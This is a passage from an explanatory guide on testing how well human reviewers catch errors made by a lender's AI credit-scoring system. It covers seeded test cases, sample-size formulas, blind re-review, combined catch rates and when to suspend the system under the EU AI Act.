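Other parts of the drafts would help the lender more. In the European draft, an "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover a case that expires unread. If harm is irreversible, the draft requires records to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months for a wrong refusal. The international draft requires timestamps to be as accurate as the event's role demands. This matters when the override and the message pass through different programs.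 If the programs' clocks differ by two minutes, an override that came a minute too late can appear to have come in time.

### Seeded errors

Even a complete log doesn't contain the right answer, so it can't show whether a reviewer who agreed with the system should have done so. A *seeded error* is a known wrong case that the lender places in the review queue to test whether reviewers notice it. The share of seeded errors they correct estimates their detection rate. Airport security tests screeners in the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the image was a test.

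The lender could add five seeds a day and have 100 after 20 working days. It should also add some outputs known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

Seeds take up reviewers' time. With four reviewers, five more cases a day would raise the share of cases waiting over ten minutes from 9.6% to about 11%. Adding seeds only at quiet times would avoid this, but the lender would be measuring only how well its reviewers do when they aren't busy.

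### How many seeds the lender needs

Suppose the lender wants evidence that its reviewers catch at least 90% of errors. If their true rate were exactly 90%, they would catch 29 seeds in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. At any lower rate, the chance would be smaller still. So 29 seeds with no misses support a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. For another target rate *r*, the number of seeds is

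n = ln 0.05 / ln r, rounded up

This gives 59 seeds for a rate of 95% and 299 for 99%.

Even reviewers who catch 95% of errors would fail the 29-seed test about 77% of the time, because they would miss at least one seed. A test that allows one miss needs 46 seeds to support the same conclusion. The lender has to choose the test in advance, because if it kept adding seeds until reviewers caught 29 in a row, weaker reviewers would eventually pass too.

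A lender that expects something like 70% needs an estimate instead of a pass mark. If reviewers correct a share *d* of *n* seeds, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

With 70 corrections out of 100 seeds, the margin of error is 9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 61% and 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeds. Two rounds of 100 seeds each would have to differ by about 13 points before the lender could be confident that detection had changed.

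If four reviewers share the 100 seeds, each gets 25, and the margin of error for one person is 18 points. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but a bonus or warning based on 25 seeds would mostly reflect luck.

### Making seeds realistic

The formulas work only if the seeds resemble real errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of misread salaries and 40% of errors that call for judgement, and real errors are split evenly between the two. Reviewers then catch 65% of real errors. If 80% of the seeds are misread salaries, because those are easier to create, the test will give a detection rate of 80%. Using more seeds would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

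The lender's collection of old errors has a similar bias, since it contains only errors that someone noticed. Errors that an expert finds in the random sample of unflagged cases make better seeds. The lender should also vary the seeds, because 20 copies of the same payslip error mostly test whether reviewers remember the first one.

Reviewers may recognise seeds by small signs, such as an unfamiliar employer or a file without the usual blurred scans, and will then read those files more carefully than the others. The lender can check for this by asking reviewers, after a test, to pick out the seeds from a mixed set of files. If they do much better than chance, the test overestimates detection.

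The lender should tell reviewers that it uses seeds but not when. Secret testing would damage trust once someone found out. Knowing that any case might be a test could also make reviewers more careful with all of them, which is a benefit as long as the testing continues. If the lender tested only for one announced month, it would learn only how its reviewers behave during that month.

Seeds also make errors more common, which makes them easier for people to find. Five seeds raise the share of wrong outputs only from 24% to 25% among the 300 flagged cases, but would raise it from under 1% to about 9% among the 57 unflagged files in the daily random sample. Seeding therefore works much better for flagged cases.

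### Keeping a seed from taking effect

If a lender tested a reviewer by changing a correct approval to a refusal in a real application, and the reviewer missed the error, the applicant would be refused a loan because of the test. For this reason, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, would confine deliberate errors to test environments.

A live seed, meaning a test case planted among real ones, can be reasonably safe if the applicant is invented. The lender could take an old file, change the name, address and account number, and mark the case in a field that reviewers can't see. The message program, which is the last step before anything reaches the applicant, should block every message for a marked case, whatever the reviewer does and even if the case expires. The lender should test that block before it adds the first seed.

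A seed could have other effects besides the message. The scoring software might request a report from a credit agency, which could leave a trace on the record of a real person with a similar name. The seed could also enter the lender's loan statistics or the data that the provider uses to retrain the model. Every program that receives the case therefore has to recognise the mark. If the lender can't guarantee this, it should stay with a test environment and treat the result as the best its reviewers can do.

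### Blind re-review

The lender can also measure how well reviewers detect real errors. In a *blind re-review*, an expert judges a case again without seeing the system's output, the first reviewer's decision or whether that decision overrode the system. This adds no invented cases to the queue and lets the lender measure both missed errors and false overrides.

The lender should sample overrides and agreements separately, since agreements are much more common. Four reviewers review about 271 cases a day in time and override about 56. Around 10 of those overrides are false, and about 20 of the 215 agreements leave a wrong output in place. If an expert re-reads ten of each every day for 20 days, the lender can estimate its detection rate at 70%, with a range from about 60% to 78%. That is roughly as precise as using 100 seeds, but at 15 minutes a file it takes 100 hours of an expert's time,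 while the seeds take reviewers only about ten hours.

The expert may also be wrong, or may disagree on a borderline file, so a second expert should read some of the same files. If the two disagree about one file in ten, the lender can't tell whether the 9% of agreements that look wrong are real errors. Re-review also comes too late for the applicant whose file the expert reads.

### Comparison with unaided decisions

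Reviewers may miss an error because it is hard to spot, or because the system's output misled them. To tell which, the lender can give reviewers a set of files with known errors and show the output for a random half. If they catch many more errors in the files without the output, the output is misleading them. A second reviewer can see the output for the other half instead, so that each file is tested both ways without anyone reading it twice.

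The number of files the lender needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to find. In the British mammogram experiment, detection fell from 71% to 39% when readers used the AI tool. A fall that large would show up in 80% of tests with about 35 files in each half. To find a fall from 70% to 55% equally often, the lender would need about 160 in each half.

The lender can make a version of this comparison with less effort from its everyday records, because its screen hides the output until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. If she often starts with the right judgement and then makes the wrong final decision, the output is changing her mind for the worse. But her first judgement is not fully unaided, since she knows that the software flagged the case and why.

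### The combined catch rate

The *combined catch rate* is the share of all wrong outputs that staff correct before they take effect. A correction requires that the software flags the case, that a reviewer gets to it in time and that she recognises the error, so the rate is

signal recall × on-time share × reviewer detection rate

The lender's signal recall is 60%. With four reviewers, 90.4% of flagged cases get a reviewer within ten minutes. Suppose no team leader is free to take the remaining cases and the software releases them without review. With a detection rate of 70%, the combined catch rate is 0.60 × 0.904 × 0.70, or 38%, so staff correct about 46 of the day's 120 wrong outputs.

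The other 74 errors go out. The software never flags 48 of them, about seven reach reviewers too late, and reviewers see the remaining 19 or 20 but let them through. Even perfect reviewers could not raise the rate above 54%, because the other errors would never reach them in time.

| Arrangement | Combined catch rate | Corrected, of 120 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers, as now | 38% | 46 |
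| A fifth reviewer | 42% | 50 |
| Four reviewers, detection rate of 85% | 46% | 55 |
| Four reviewers, signal recall of 80% | 51% | 61 |
| A fifth reviewer and signal recall of 80% | 56% | 67 |

A better signal helps most, if the software can find more errors without flagging more cases. If reaching 80% recall took 400 flags a day instead of 300, cases would arrive as fast as four reviewers could handle them. The lender would then need the fifth reviewer as well, and the rate would be about 50%. Holding late cases instead of releasing them would raise the current rate to 42%, the same as adding a fifth reviewer, but about 29 applicants a day would wait longer for an answer.

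These figures are approximate because they leave out the 1% or so of cases that a reviewer opens in time but doesn't finish, and they ignore that released cases would shorten the queue for the rest. The rates used in the calculation add more uncertainty. After a month with 100 seeds and the random sample of unflagged cases, the lender could say only that its combined catch rate was probably between about 27% and 49%. Most of that range comes from signal recall, because the sample contains only about ten errors.

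A month's data therefore couldn't show that a fifth reviewer had raised the rate from 38% to 42%. The log could show the increase indirectly, since it gives the exact share of cases that reviewers opened in time. The lender should track the three parts separately as well as their product.

### How to read an override rate

In the current arrangement, reviewers override the output in about 56 of the 271 cases they review, or 21%. Even so, 74 wrong outputs reach applicants each day, and about 10 of the overrides replace a correct output with a wrong one. A manager or an auditor who looked only at the override rate would see active oversight and miss these errors.

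Reviewers who overrode 21% of cases at random would have the same override rate, but they would correct only about 13 wrong outputs a day and overturn about 42 correct ones. The override rate combines the detection rate with the false override rate, and neither can be worked out from it alone. It also omits every case that the software didn't flag.

A change in the override rate is more informative, but it can have several causes. If the rate fell from 21% to 10%, reviewers might have become careless, or the provider might have fixed the part-year pay error, leaving fewer wrong outputs among those flagged. If reviewers still catch 70% of the seeds, the system has probably improved. A rate close to zero is reason to run a test at once, because about 24% of the lender's flagged outputs are wrong and a competent reviewer would have to override some of them.

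### When the results call for a change

Each part of the combined catch rate has a different remedy, so the lender needs to know which part is low before it spends money.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An expert finds many errors among unflagged cases, or most of them in one group | Change the signal |
| Reviewers catch most seeds, but many real cases wait too long | Add reviewers, or hold late cases |
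| Reviewers open cases in time but miss seeds, or change right judgements to wrong ones after seeing the output | Redesign the review |
| Overrides don't reach applicants, or a known fault harms people and reviewers can't catch it | Suspend the system until someone has fixed it |

Adding staff would not fix a poor screen, and more training would not help reviewers if the signal they rely on misses the errors. A low detection rate should also be investigated before anyone blames the reviewers. If they miss planted errors mostly in files they opened late, they need more time.

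Overrides that don't take effect are the most urgent finding because they make every other figure overstate what oversight achieves. If the log shows that the message program sent a refusal after a reviewer had approved the loan, the lender should hold all unsent results until it knows how many other cases the fault affected.

The average can also hide a reason to suspend. In the earlier example, the software flagged only five of the 40 wrong outputs for applicants who had changed jobs. With four reviewers, staff would correct about three of those 40, a combined catch rate of 8%, compared with an average of 38% for all applicants. Review would hardly reduce the harm from a fault that the lender already knew about.

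Article 26 would then probably require the lender to suspend the system. The lender could hold back only the results based on part-year pay, but the article refers to suspending the system and doesn't say whether a partial stop is enough. The lender should therefore ask the provider and the authority. Someone outside the lending department should decide whether to suspend, because that department would have to work without the scores.
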